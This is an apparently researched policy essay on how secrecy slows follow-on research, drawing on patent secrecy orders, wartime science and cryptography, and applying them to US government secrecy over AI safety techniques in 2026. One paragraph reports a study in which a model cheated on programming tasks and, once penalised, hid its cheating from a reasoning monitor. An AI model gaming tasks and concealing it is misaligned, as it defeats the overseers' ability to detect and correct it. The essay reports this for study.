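The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required the patent office to publish most applications filed on or after 29 November 2000 after 18 months. In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) estimate that this made inventions public about a year and a half earlier; their 2022 working paper gives two years. Either figure implies that by then patents took three years or more to be granted, much longer than the 23 months typical of the older patents in the secrecy study.

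Patent rights stayed almost the same, but the Act gave applicants a limited claim to royalties for the time between publication and grant, so owners may have gained a little.

Citations to American patents could have increased after 2000 for reasons other than the law, such as growing interest in wireless technology. Hegde and colleagues therefore compared American patents with their European "twins", which protect the same inventions in Europe but which the law did not affect. Growing interest in a technology should increase citations to both twins, so only an additional increase for the American twin would count as an effect of the law.

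American patents received more citations after the change, and received them sooner. Citations rose by 15 per cent, according to VoxEU's *Patent publication and innovation*.

The faster citations are partly automatic, because examiners and inventors can cite an application as soon as it is public. The increase in the number of citations is better evidence that knowledge spread, but it is hard to interpret because these inventions had European twins. The European office already published applications after 18 months, so anyone who read European documents could learn of the inventions before the American law changed. Some of the additional citations may have replaced citations to the European twin, in which case 15 per cent is too high an estimate of the effect. But the effect may have been larger for inventions without a twin, which had not been public anywhere.

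Baruffaldi and Simeth (2020), in *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion*, instead compared applications filed in the weeks before and after the law took effect on 29 November 2000. The two groups should describe similar inventions, but only the later applications came under the new rule. This design largely avoids the problem of slow changes in citation habits. However, applicants who wanted to keep their inventions secret for longer could have hurried to file before the deadline, which would make the two groups different.

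Earlier publication also seems to have reduced duplicate research. Hegde and colleagues found that highly similar patents overlapped less after the change, while distant but related ones overlapped more. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications. If two firms were developing the same valve under the old rule, the second might learn of the first one's application only after three years of work, and then have to drop its own. Under the new rule, it would learn after 18 months and could develop something different. Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues reached the same conclusion about duplication in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*.

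Secrecy orders presumably do the opposite, causing firms to spend money on inventions that already exist. Neither study of secrecy orders measures this waste, because both count only missing follow-on inventions. A duplicate could even make the harm look smaller if its inventor patents it and cites the same older patents as the secret invention.

The working paper *Patent Publication and Innovation*, by Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, reported that companies whose patents had taken one standard deviation longer to be granted increased their research spending by 4 per cent after the law required early publication. Critics had feared that early publication would discourage research by helping imitators. The companies with longer delays gained the most information, because inventions in their fields had been kept secret for longest. But these companies may also have been concentrated in a few industries,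 where research could have grown for other reasons.

An increase in citations does not necessarily mean a proportional increase in progress. The model in the first draft of *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018) predicted that earlier publication would lead to more patents, but that the average patent would be less original and a smaller step forward. This is plausible because an inventor who knows what others are doing can make small improvements to their work.

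Some of the additional follow-on inventions may also have come from licensing, which gives the licensee both the information and permission to use it. Furman and colleagues cite research on the same law which found that many inventors chose to disclose early and reached licensing deals sooner as a result. Disclosure can therefore benefit the owner too, and a secrecy order hides an invention from potential customers as well as from other inventors.

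### Science after 1914

The third case does not involve patents, because a published scientific result carries no exclusive right. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied what happened when the First World War divided scientists into an Allied camp, led by Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp around Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the war, Allied scientists excluded their German and Austrian colleagues from most international conferences. The boycott weakened over time and ended in 1926.

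The researchers measured how long journals took to reach Harvard, using the stamps that librarians put on them when they arrived. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal arrived about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. The British journal *Nature* took 10 days before the war and 27 during it. Large international congresses nearly stopped, with seven from 1915 to 1918, compared with 443 from 1900 to 1914.

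Scientists then cited recent work from the other camp much less. In 35,126 papers, its share of citations fell by 22 percentage points relative to work from the author's own country, a drop of about 85 per cent. Most scientists probably hadn't seen the newer papers, since they still cited what the enemy had published before the war. If they had left out enemy research from spite, they should have stopped citing the older work too.

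To measure the effect on research, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 university scientists in medicine, biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics from 1905 to 1930. Some fields had depended on enemy research more than others. Among citations to the most important work, American biochemists had given 32 per cent to the other camp before the war, whereas American biologists had given only 6 per cent. If the loss of information mattered, biochemists should have fallen behind. In simplified form, the equation is:

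Yᵢₜ = β₁ · EnemyRelianceᵢ · Postₜ + β₂ · AllyRelianceᵢ · Postₜ + αᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

Y is the number of papers that scientist *i* published in 160 leading journals in year *t*, measured in standard deviations for the field. EnemyReliance is the share of prewar citations in the scientist's field and country that went to top research from the other camp, and AllyReliance is the same share for foreign countries in the scientist's own camp. Top research means the 1 per cent of papers most cited to date. Post is 1 after 1914, and α and δ remove constant differences between scientists and changes common to all of them. The full equation also controls for reliance on less important research and for career age.

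β₁ is −1.73. If enemy research made up six percentage points more of the citations in one field than in another, scientists in the first field published about 0.10 standard deviations fewer papers a year after 1914. That is roughly the difference between American biochemists and biologists. It amounts to 0.15 papers a year, or 33 per cent of the biochemists' output, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 9 to 57 per cent.

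Access to the best work seems to have mattered most. The estimate shrinks to −0.78 when top research means the most cited 3 per cent of papers, and to −0.38 for the most cited 5 per cent, though the latter could be due to chance. Productive scientists also lost far more than others. Papers that later led to a Nobel Prize nomination became rarer among scientists who had relied on enemy research, but the sample included only 234 nominees, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

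The loss seems to have affected technology too. Iaria and colleagues took words that scientists had introduced in paper titles and searched for them in more than 2.5 million US patents from 1920 to 1979. "Magnetron", the name of a tube later used in radar, appeared 9,638 times, and "electroencephalogram" seven times. Scientists who had relied on top enemy research introduced fewer words that later appeared in patents. Inventors therefore had fewer new scientific ideas to use, though word counts don't measure how valuable the missing inventions would have been.

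Other wartime disruptions, such as students going to the front and professors working on weapons, could explain the result only if they were worse in fields that had relied on enemy research. The estimate barely changes when Iaria and colleagues compare scientists only with others in the same camp, broad field and year (−1.67), or when they also leave out chemists, who did the most weapons research (−1.72). They also matched 6,500 obituaries to the sample and found that scientists who had relied on foreign research were not more likely to die. A similar decline appears within the United States, where no fighting took place, although with only 11 fields it narrowly misses statistical significance.

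A loss of supplies is harder to rule out as an explanation, because American laboratories had bought many of their chemicals and instruments from Germany before the war. A biochemist who relied on German papers may also have relied on German reagents, and leaving out the chemists doesn't solve this problem for biochemistry. The war also ended visits and joint work, through which scientists learn things that journals don't print. Unlike the loss of reagents, this is still a loss of information.

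It is also uncertain whether the division into camps caused the damage. Scientists who had relied on foreign research from their own camp also published less. Their estimated decline is about half as large as that of scientists who had relied on research from the opposing camp, but both this smaller decline and the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.14 for the difference). This uncertainty matters little for the comparison with secrecy orders, because contact with friendly countries also suffered, though less.

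The affected scientists had not caught up by 1930, four years after the boycott ended. This resembles the continuing loss after the more recent secrecy orders ended, and suggests that research which scientists miss while they lack information may not happen later.

### How much of the harm comes from lost information

Later research changed in all three cases, although patent rights changed little or not at all. Losing access to information can therefore reduce later research on its own, and it probably explains much of the fall in follow-on inventions under secrecy orders.

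The firms that left their fields after the Second World War had lost their patents and the opportunity to sell their inventions. These losses are a more likely reason that small firms gave up than a lack of information, since the firms knew their own inventions. Lack of information may have contributed if other firms' inventions in the field were also secret.

Dividing the 15 per cent increase from earlier publication by the 41 per cent fall under secrecy orders does not give the share of the fall that comes from lost information, because the first figure counts citations to the patents themselves and the second counts citations to older patents. Secrecy orders are also more restrictive than late publication was. Before 2000, an inventor waiting for a patent could still sell the product or present it at a conference, whereas a secrecy order usually forbids both and often lasts longer, so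 it should remove more information. But military inventions may have fewer potential users than ordinary ones, so less research may depend on knowing about them.

The harm from lost information could even exceed the net harm of a secrecy order, if withholding the patent encourages other people to work on the same idea. There is some evidence that it might. Iaria and colleagues cite several studies in which patent rights made it more expensive to build on earlier work. In one of them, Moser and Voena (2012) found that American inventors patented more in the 1930s after the United States had allowed domestic firms to use German patents.

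The kind of information that matters also differs by field. Radar was one of the largest classes among the secret patents of 1982 to 2000, and engineers in electrical fields say they gain little from reading patents. In those fields, most of the harm probably came from the ban on articles, talks and demonstrations. In chemistry, withholding the patent document may have done considerable harm by itself.

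## Cryptography as a case of secrecy over defensive research

The history of cryptography offers only a few cases of secrecy and no control group, so it cannot yield percentages like those in the two studies of secrecy orders. It is still useful as a closer parallel to AI safety techniques than radar or synthetic rubber are, because the research was mathematical, much of it took place at universities, and the same results served both defence and attack.

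For decades, governments did most of this research in secret. Nearly half of the wartime cryptography applications that became patents had been under a secrecy order, and some inventions never reached the patent office at all. In 1937 an Army board decided that two machines by the cryptologist William Friedman were too important for a patent application, according to the House Committee on Government Operations report *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). In 1980 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had only seven secrecy orders in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

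By then banks and computer networks needed encryption too, and academics had begun to publish on it. In January 1979 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, said he worried that foreign governments could use published research to improve their ciphers, and that the NSA would then be unable to read their messages. He also worried that the research could weaken the NSA's own devices.

### Two secrecy orders in 1978

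George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a cipher device to protect computers from intruders. He applied for a patent in October 1977 and received a secrecy order six months later, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The patent office did not tell him why he had to keep silent, for how long, or whether he could appeal.

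Nobody on Davida's side filed a formal petition. The university's administration seems to have got the order lifted by other means, according to *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978), a source from the applicant's side. The patent office rescinded the order in June 1978. Inman later told *Science* that the order had been a mistake by middle managers, because the material was already in the open literature.

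Inman rejected the complaint that the order had interfered with academic freedom. He said that people who apply for a patent want to profit from an idea, not share it, and that Davida could have published in a journal without any trouble. The House committee pointed out that some applicants do want to share. Goodyear, for example, had applied for patents on a way to dispose of toxic chemicals and planned to give them to the public for free. Inman's point about journals also shows that the system was haphazard, since the same idea could be restricted or not depending on whether its author had applied for a patent.

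The other order applied to private inventors, or "John Does". Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle wanted to sell an inexpensive radio scrambler. *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021) quotes an internal history that describes a disagreement among NSA staff over whether to keep the device secret. The directorates for research and for protecting communications opposed secrecy. One official noted that so many public systems already used the same technique that it was "too late to try to close the door". The operations directorate wanted an order, and Inman sided with it. He told *Science* that in doubtful cases the agency should "err on the side of national security", much as the wartime reviewers had done.

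Inman also said he had introduced a higher-level review after the press reported on Davida's case, and that Nicolai's application had gone through it. The internal history dates the evaluation of Nicolai's application to April 1978, the month of Davida's order, so the sequence is unclear. Either way, the extra review did not prevent an order that two directorates thought unnecessary.

Nicolai and his partners fought the order in public. Senator Warren Magnuson wrote to the NSA on their behalf in June. They took their story to *Science*, which published it on 8 September, and newspapers and broadcasters followed, as Reason's *Data Privacy* recounts. Magnuson asked the Secretary of Commerce to give them a hearing. They never got one, but the order ended on 11 October. The NSA explained that the danger was less severe than it had first thought.

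The inventors also claimed $2.5 million in compensation. The Army refused, according to a military summary printed in the House Committee on Government Operations hearings, *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1981). The Army argued that the order had ended before the application was ready for allowance, so the government had never withheld a patent. The same claim was still pending at the NSA.

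The two orders probably did little direct harm to later research. Davida's lasted about two months and Nicolai's at most about six, and de Rassenfosse and colleagues found no detectable loss from orders shorter than a year. But these orders may have been short because a university, a senator and the press supported the inventors. An inventor who quietly obeyed would not have attracted such attention, so these two cases are a poor guide to the typical order. When the Federation of American Scientists (2009) wrote about the programme three decades later, no court had yet tested whether secrecy orders on private inventors violate the right to free speech.

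### Pressure on papers and grants

Researchers who did not apply for patents came under pressure in other ways. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that presenting cryptographic research could violate export law. Martin Hellman and others at Stanford, who were due to give a talk on such work, consulted the university's lawyers and went ahead, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

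The Senate intelligence committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own. It found no government harassment of researchers but said that vague rules created uncertainty that was bad for creative work. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required scientists to get permission before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas, but Inman disagreed.

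Research grants were another source of pressure. From 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science, sent cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment. In August 1980 it told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the best-known public-key cipher, that it would not fund parts of his proposal. The NSA wanted to fund them itself. Adleman said he would not take its money, partly because he feared losing his funding if the agency wanted to classify his results and he refused. The prospect of secrecy therefore affected a leading researcher's choice of funder even without a secrecy order. It is unknown how many others avoided the field for similar reasons.

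### Voluntary review of papers

Inman wanted more power than the patent and export laws gave him. His model was the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons can be secret even if a private person produced it without government help. He believed such a system would work only if researchers agreed to it.

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the NSF-funded Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its members included Davida as well as the NSA's general counsel and representatives of scientific societies. On 29 May 1980 they voted 7 to 1 to design a system of restraint before publication and decide afterwards whether they wanted it.

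Under the draft they discussed that October, authors and publishers would voluntarily send papers on a narrowly defined set of topics to the NSA. If the NSA's staff objected and could not settle the matter with the author, the paper would go to five people with security clearances. The NSA's director would choose two of them, and the President's science adviser would choose the other three from outside government. The five would advise the director on whether the government should try to stop publication. Both the staff and the government would have to act within strict time limits.

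The House committee welcomed the talks but objected that the members had accepted the danger to national security "on faith". The NSA had told them it could not reveal the evidence. They had not received the Justice Department's opinion either, although it bore directly on whether such a system was legal. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who attended one of the meetings, complained that few members knew much about cryptology and that some had worked as consultants for the NSA.

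The group recommended voluntary review in February 1981, and Davida dissented. The best-known later dispute over review before publication came in 1989, when Xerox sent the NSA a paper by Ralph Merkle describing new ciphers. The NSA asked Xerox, which had large government contracts, not to publish it, and the company agreed. But an outside reader passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

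Voluntary review did not stop open research. An annual conference on cryptography began in California in 1981, and the field grew quickly. It is harder to tell whether review changed what people worked on. Even a full count of the papers submitted for review would miss researchers who dropped a topic to avoid a dispute or ignored the review system.

### Public-key cryptography in secret and in public

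With a traditional cipher, two people must share a secret key before they can exchange messages. For every pair among 1,000 people to have its own key, someone has to deliver 499,500 keys safely. In public-key cryptography, each person publishes one key and keeps another private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can read it.

In the RSA cipher, which Rivest, Shamir and Adleman described in 1977, the recipient chooses two prime numbers, say 5 and 11, and publishes their product, 55, together with an exponent, say 3. To send the number 7, the sender calculates 7³ = 343, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 13. The recipient raises 13 to the power of 27, divides by 55 and gets the remainder 7, the original message.

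The private exponent, 27, is calculated from the two primes. Its product with 3 must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, and 3 × 27 = 81 does. It is easy to factor 55 into 5 × 11, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor a product of two primes that are hundreds of digits long.

Researchers at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had found the main ideas first:

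| Idea | In secret at GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key is possible | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| A cipher based on multiplying two primes | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

The public researchers did not know of the British work, which GCHQ did not disclose until 1997. Merkle had also found a slower method on his own in 1974, as a student at Berkeley. Secrecy therefore did not prevent rediscovery, and the public versions came only two to six years after the secret ones.

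Inman hinted at this in March 1980, when he told the House subcommittee that none of the ideas from public researchers was new and that the government had usually examined them years before. He gave no evidence, and his listeners could not check the claim. GCHQ's disclosure supports him on public-key cryptography, if "the government" includes its allies. He also said that when the government has already done research in secret, it cannot easily explain to an academic why it should not pay for the same research again. Earlier publication of patents seems to reduce this kind of duplication, but here the public gained from the duplication because it could not use the secret research.

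GCHQ seems to have made little practical use of the idea in the 1970s, when the calculations were slow and expensive. The public discovery led to much further work well before 1997. Diffie and Hellman proposed digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message, and RSA provided a practical way to make them. In 1985 Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed ciphers based on elliptic curves, which need much shorter keys. By the mid-1990s, web browsers were using public-key methods to protect credit card numbers.

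Some of the most useful follow-on research attacked published ciphers. Merkle and Hellman published a public-key cipher in 1978, and Shamir broke its basic version in 1982. In 1977, RSA's inventors issued a challenge to factor a 129-digit number, which they expected to take far longer than anyone could wait. About 600 volunteers factored it in 1994, using better mathematics and many computers. Users learned from such results which ciphers to avoid and how long their keys had to be.

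This comparison supports the view that open work attracts follow-on research, but it cannot show how much of the difference was due to openness. There were more public researchers, and they had commercial customers and worked when computers were becoming cheap. They also held patents on the main methods, which may have encouraged investment or discouraged competitors. GCHQ had a narrower task, and the comparison leaves out any uses or improvements it has kept secret. If GCHQ had published in 1973, the public work might have started a few years earlier, or researchers might still have needed better computers before they could use the idea.

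Rediscovery can also take much longer. By 1974, IBM's designers of the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for unclassified government data, knew of a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. They made the cipher resistant to it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the attack secret, as IBM's Don Coppersmith revealed in 1994. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it only around 1990. Meanwhile, Japanese engineers released a cipher called FEAL that was very vulnerable to it. They might have designed FEAL differently had they known about the attack.

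Both secrets are known today because outsiders made the same discoveries and the original discoverers later spoke up, so these cases probably make rediscovery look more common and faster than it is.

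## Which secrecy powers and practices reach AI safety techniques

AI safety techniques spread much like the ciphers that academics published from 1976 onwards. Companies, universities and non-profit groups develop most of the known techniques and usually publish them without asking the government or waiting for a patent.

### How AI safety techniques circulate

One common technique is a classifier, a model that screens what people ask an AI system and what it answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one in a preprint in early 2025. Its researchers listed permitted and forbidden subjects, had a language model generate many sample conversations about them, and trained classifiers to tell the permitted conversations from the forbidden ones. In 2026, as the commentator Anton Leicht recounts in *Locked Down*, Anthropic had to explain and demonstrate its classifiers to the government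 before officials accepted the release of its Fable 5 model.

Developers can also use one model to read another's reasoning, because many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In a March 2025 preprint, OpenAI researchers reported that a second model could read these steps and detect plans to cheat on programming tasks. They also found that penalising the first model during training for writing down such plans could lead it to cheat without mentioning it.

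A newer line of work deals with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote a 2026 paper on evaluating agents, gave the example of booking a flight. A test that checks only whether the agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way, so the evaluator has to read the full record of its steps.

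Researchers often release code as well. In October 2025 Anthropic published Petri, a program in which one model tests another through simulated conversations and a third scores the results. The larger companies also describe their safety tests in the reports, often called system cards, that they publish with new models.

A secrecy order requires a patent application, so it could reach little AI safety work. Patents play a small part in this field because they take years to obtain, and the Supreme Court's *Alice* decision of 2014 made it harder to patent abstract ideas that run on a computer. An order also comes too late if the researchers have already published, which American law lets them do up to a year before applying. The main exception would be a company that files before it publishes. If a defence agency then asked for an order, the company would have to hold back the paper and the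 code too.

### The 2012 proposal for economic secrecy

In April 2012 the patent office asked the public whether it should also issue secrecy orders on *economically* significant inventions. A House subcommittee had asked it to look into the idea. The concern was that publication after 18 months lets foreign competitors design around an American invention before its inventor has a patent or has raised money.

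Economic importance is a much broader test than harm to national security, and it could have covered a lot of commercial software. Firms and lobbying groups objected that it would reduce research and disclosure. Applicants who give up foreign patents could also ask the patent office not to publish their applications, a milder remedy than a secrecy order. Congress did not create the new power, and the law on secrecy orders still requires a risk to national security.

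### What the government can classify

Classification does not depend on patents. Under President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526, officials may classify information only if it is owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it. They must also be able to describe the damage to national security that disclosure could cause. If they have significant doubt about the need to classify something, they should leave it unclassified, whereas Inman wanted the NSA to choose secrecy in doubtful cases.

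A technique that a company develops with its own money therefore seems to fall outside the system, however sensitive it is. Showing it to an agency does not obviously change that. But officials can classify the agency's own notes and test results, which belong to the government.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes this more likely. The order, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, requires several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

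These tests measure what a model can do, not whether it behaves as intended, so they are not quite AI safety techniques. But a test of whether a model can break into a computer could easily become a test of whether it does so without being asked.

As of early November 2026, there was no public evidence that the government had classified any AI safety technique. This is fairly weak evidence that no classified technique exists, because an agency that developed one in secret would have no reason to announce it. GCHQ, for example, kept its invention of public-key cryptography secret for 27 years.

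### Contracts and security clearances

The government can also restrict work it pays for. A defence contract can require the contractor to get approval before releasing even unclassified information about the work. University researchers have more protection. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government should not restrict the results of fundamental research it funds unless it classifies them.

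In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so these restrictions can affect companies that do much of the published safety research. They apply only to the contracted work.

Security clearances may have a wider effect. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence must let the government review related writing before they publish it, even after they leave the job. A company researcher who helps with classified tests and also writes public papers on testing might find it hard to keep the classified work separate from the papers.

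Executive Order 14409 also provides for nondisclosure terms when a company gives the government early access to a model. The terms seem intended to protect the company's secrets, but the order does not specify who must keep what secret. The order rules out reading its section on frontier models as authorising a mandatory licence or government clearance before anyone publishes or releases a model, but it does not change agencies' powers under other laws.

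### Export controls

Export law restricts technical information as well as goods. The Commerce Department's rules can cover unpublished technology, and a company may need a licence to share it even with a foreign employee in the United States. This could matter for AI companies, which employ many foreign researchers. But the rules generally do not apply to information that its owner has published, or to fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. The rules therefore do not cover most safety techniques in preprints.

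If the government required permission before publication, it would face the constitutional objection that Justice Department lawyers raised over cryptography in 1978. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment also protects source code, though the government may still regulate it for good enough reasons.

Models are easier to restrict than papers. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days in the summer of 2026. Outside researchers cannot test a model that is offline, so such an order can interrupt safety research without making any technique secret.

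### The nuclear exception

Information about nuclear weapons is different because the government can restrict it without owning it. Information ordinarily starts out open and becomes classified only when the government acts, according to *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton. But under the Atomic Energy Act, certain information about nuclear weapons is "restricted data" from the moment anyone creates it, in a government laboratory or elsewhere.

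The courts have never fully tested this rule. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the law.

The Act applies to AI safety work only where that work involves nuclear secrets. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear bomb needs questions and correct answers, some of which may be restricted data. The technique can still be public. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic described the general approach and reported 96 per cent accuracy in early tests, but outsiders could not check the nuclear details.

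No 2026 law seems to have created a similar rule for AI. The bill closest in subject is the ATOMIC Act, which two House members introduced in July. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced models for nuclear risks, including whether they get around safety measures or behave deceptively (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026). Deseret News (2026) reported that the bill would count it as an "AI nuclear incident" when a model generates restricted data.

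The bill appears to use the existing category of restricted data without extending it to AI techniques. It could still increase secrecy indirectly, because the government would own any new tests for deception that its laboratories developed under this programme and could classify them.

In early October, KIOS's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported that Congress had passed no law broadly regulating AI. Some pending bills would require more openness. De Mooy mentions the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would impose transparency rules and independent audits on developers of frontier systems.

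Trump's Executive Order 14434 of 29 September tells agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" but does not change any statute. It requires officials to draft a new legal definition by late November, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Only Congress could enact that definition, and the order does not specify whether the draft will be public.

### The testing centre stops publishing

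An agency can withhold its research without classifying it. The main government body that tests AI models is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Trump administration gave it that name in June 2025 and assigned it to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, according to the Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

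A year later, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, in the Hindustan Times, reported this, citing unnamed sources. The centre continued to evaluate models internally.

The pause continued after the order's deadlines passed in early August. That month, members of Congress began asking why the centre's reports on the safety of certain AI systems no longer appeared. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre, by then renamed again, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. It is unclear whether the centre is also withholding new test methods. If it is withholding only results for particular models, other researchers lose useful information but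 not necessarily a technique.

The reasons are also unclear. The official context is national security, but unnamed people told the Hindustan Times that some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations. Staff departures may have contributed too. The centre lost one director within days in April and his replacement a few months later. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

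A decision not to publish is easier to reverse than classification. A new director could release the reports if the White House agreed, without anyone having to declassify them first. People outside government can request unclassified records under the Freedom of Information Act, although officials could refuse to release a company's trade secrets. But withholding the reports hinders researchers who want to use the results now about as much as classifying them would.

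### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 also told agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The framework lets companies give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The White House said the framework was ready by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

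Accounts of what the White House decided differ slightly. On 4 August, it would not comment on whether it planned to publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. A day later, Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reported that the White House did not plan to release the details. Leicht calls this a refusal. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) examined the uncertainty over which models it covers.

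This can happen even if the framework is not classified. The order requires a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities but does not require the voluntary framework to be classified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes the framework as confidential and adds that neither the government nor the companies have to release a review's results or even say whether one took place. OpenAI did say it had submitted its Astra model.

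Large companies seem to know more than others about the secret AI review framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the government to publish the framework. Wartime research contractors, who could ask to share secret inventions, had a similar advantage over firms with no government contract.

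This secrecy hides how the government reviews models, and it may also hide safety techniques, depending on what the reviewers do. The commentary in Semafor suggests that there may be few techniques to hide yet, because private companies know much more about AI safety than the government does. De Mooy argues that officials could publish the thresholds that trigger a review and keep the detailed tests classified. Export rules have worked this way for decades, with public limits on encryption key lengths and computing performance.

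### Security officials in charge of AI policy

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Trump's announcement, as reported in AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

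The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report would be due in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. It will also review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*, the force's charter includes finding ways to improve the government's response under *existing* authorities. The force therefore seems to have no new power to make private research secret.

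It may still change how officials use the powers they have. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that putting Clayton and the Pentagon's technology chief on the force shows an effort to treat model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. Two former officials said the testing centre's staff have also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money.

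None of this amounts to classifying safety research. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that leaves much of the checking to the companies themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations among the accord's commitments.

### What companies keep to themselves

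No federal law requires AI companies to publish their safety techniques. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it lets them redact trade secrets.

Companies also withhold models. Anthropic, for example, limited the release of its Mythos model, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. A company that does this can still publish its testing methods, but outsiders cannot easily check them. The Associated Press notes that even the independent firms Anthropic and OpenAI invite to vet their safety practices depend on the companies for access.

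Company secrecy and government secrecy are hard to separate when officials ask for secrecy informally. De Mooy thinks AI companies went along with the government's reviews in the summer of 2026 probably because resisting would have hurt them more. Leicht expects them to accept a lot of control, partly because they fear something worse and partly because they worry about the risks of their own models. Both are commentators, and neither describes a case of officials asking a company to withhold a safety paper.

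A government agency would not need a new law to ask for a paper on AI safety techniques to be held back. The NSA did not need one in 1989, when it asked Xerox to hold back Merkle's paper on ciphers.

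## What the cases share and how far they apply to AI safety techniques

No published study seems to have used the research on secrecy orders to estimate what secrecy over AI safety techniques would cost. The nearest evidence comes from seven cases:

| Case | What people lacked | Who lacked it | For how long | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy orders, 1940–45 | Patents and all information about the inventions | Nearly everyone, but contractors could ask to share | About six months to three years | Chance that any later patent cites the secret one | 13 points lower after long secrecy than after short, but no detectable change for contractors |
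| Secrecy orders on patents filed 1982–2000 | The same | Nearly everyone outside government | More than three years | Citations to antecedent patents | 29% to 41% lower |
| US patent libraries, 1975–97 | Complete patents to search and read | Inventors far from a patent library | Until one opened nearby | Local patents per person | 18% higher after the opening |
| Earlier publication of US applications, from 2000 | Pending applications | Everyone | About 18 months less than before | Citations | 15% higher |
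| Science after 1914 | Journals and conferences from the other camp | Scientists in both camps | Until 1926, less strictly after the war | Papers in leading journals | American biochemists lost about 33% of their output relative to biologists |
| Public-key cryptography | The whole idea | Everyone outside GCHQ and its allies | 23 to 27 years | Time to rediscovery | 2 to 6 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | A way to attack ciphers | Nearly everyone outside IBM and the NSA | About 16 years | Time to rediscovery | About 16 years |

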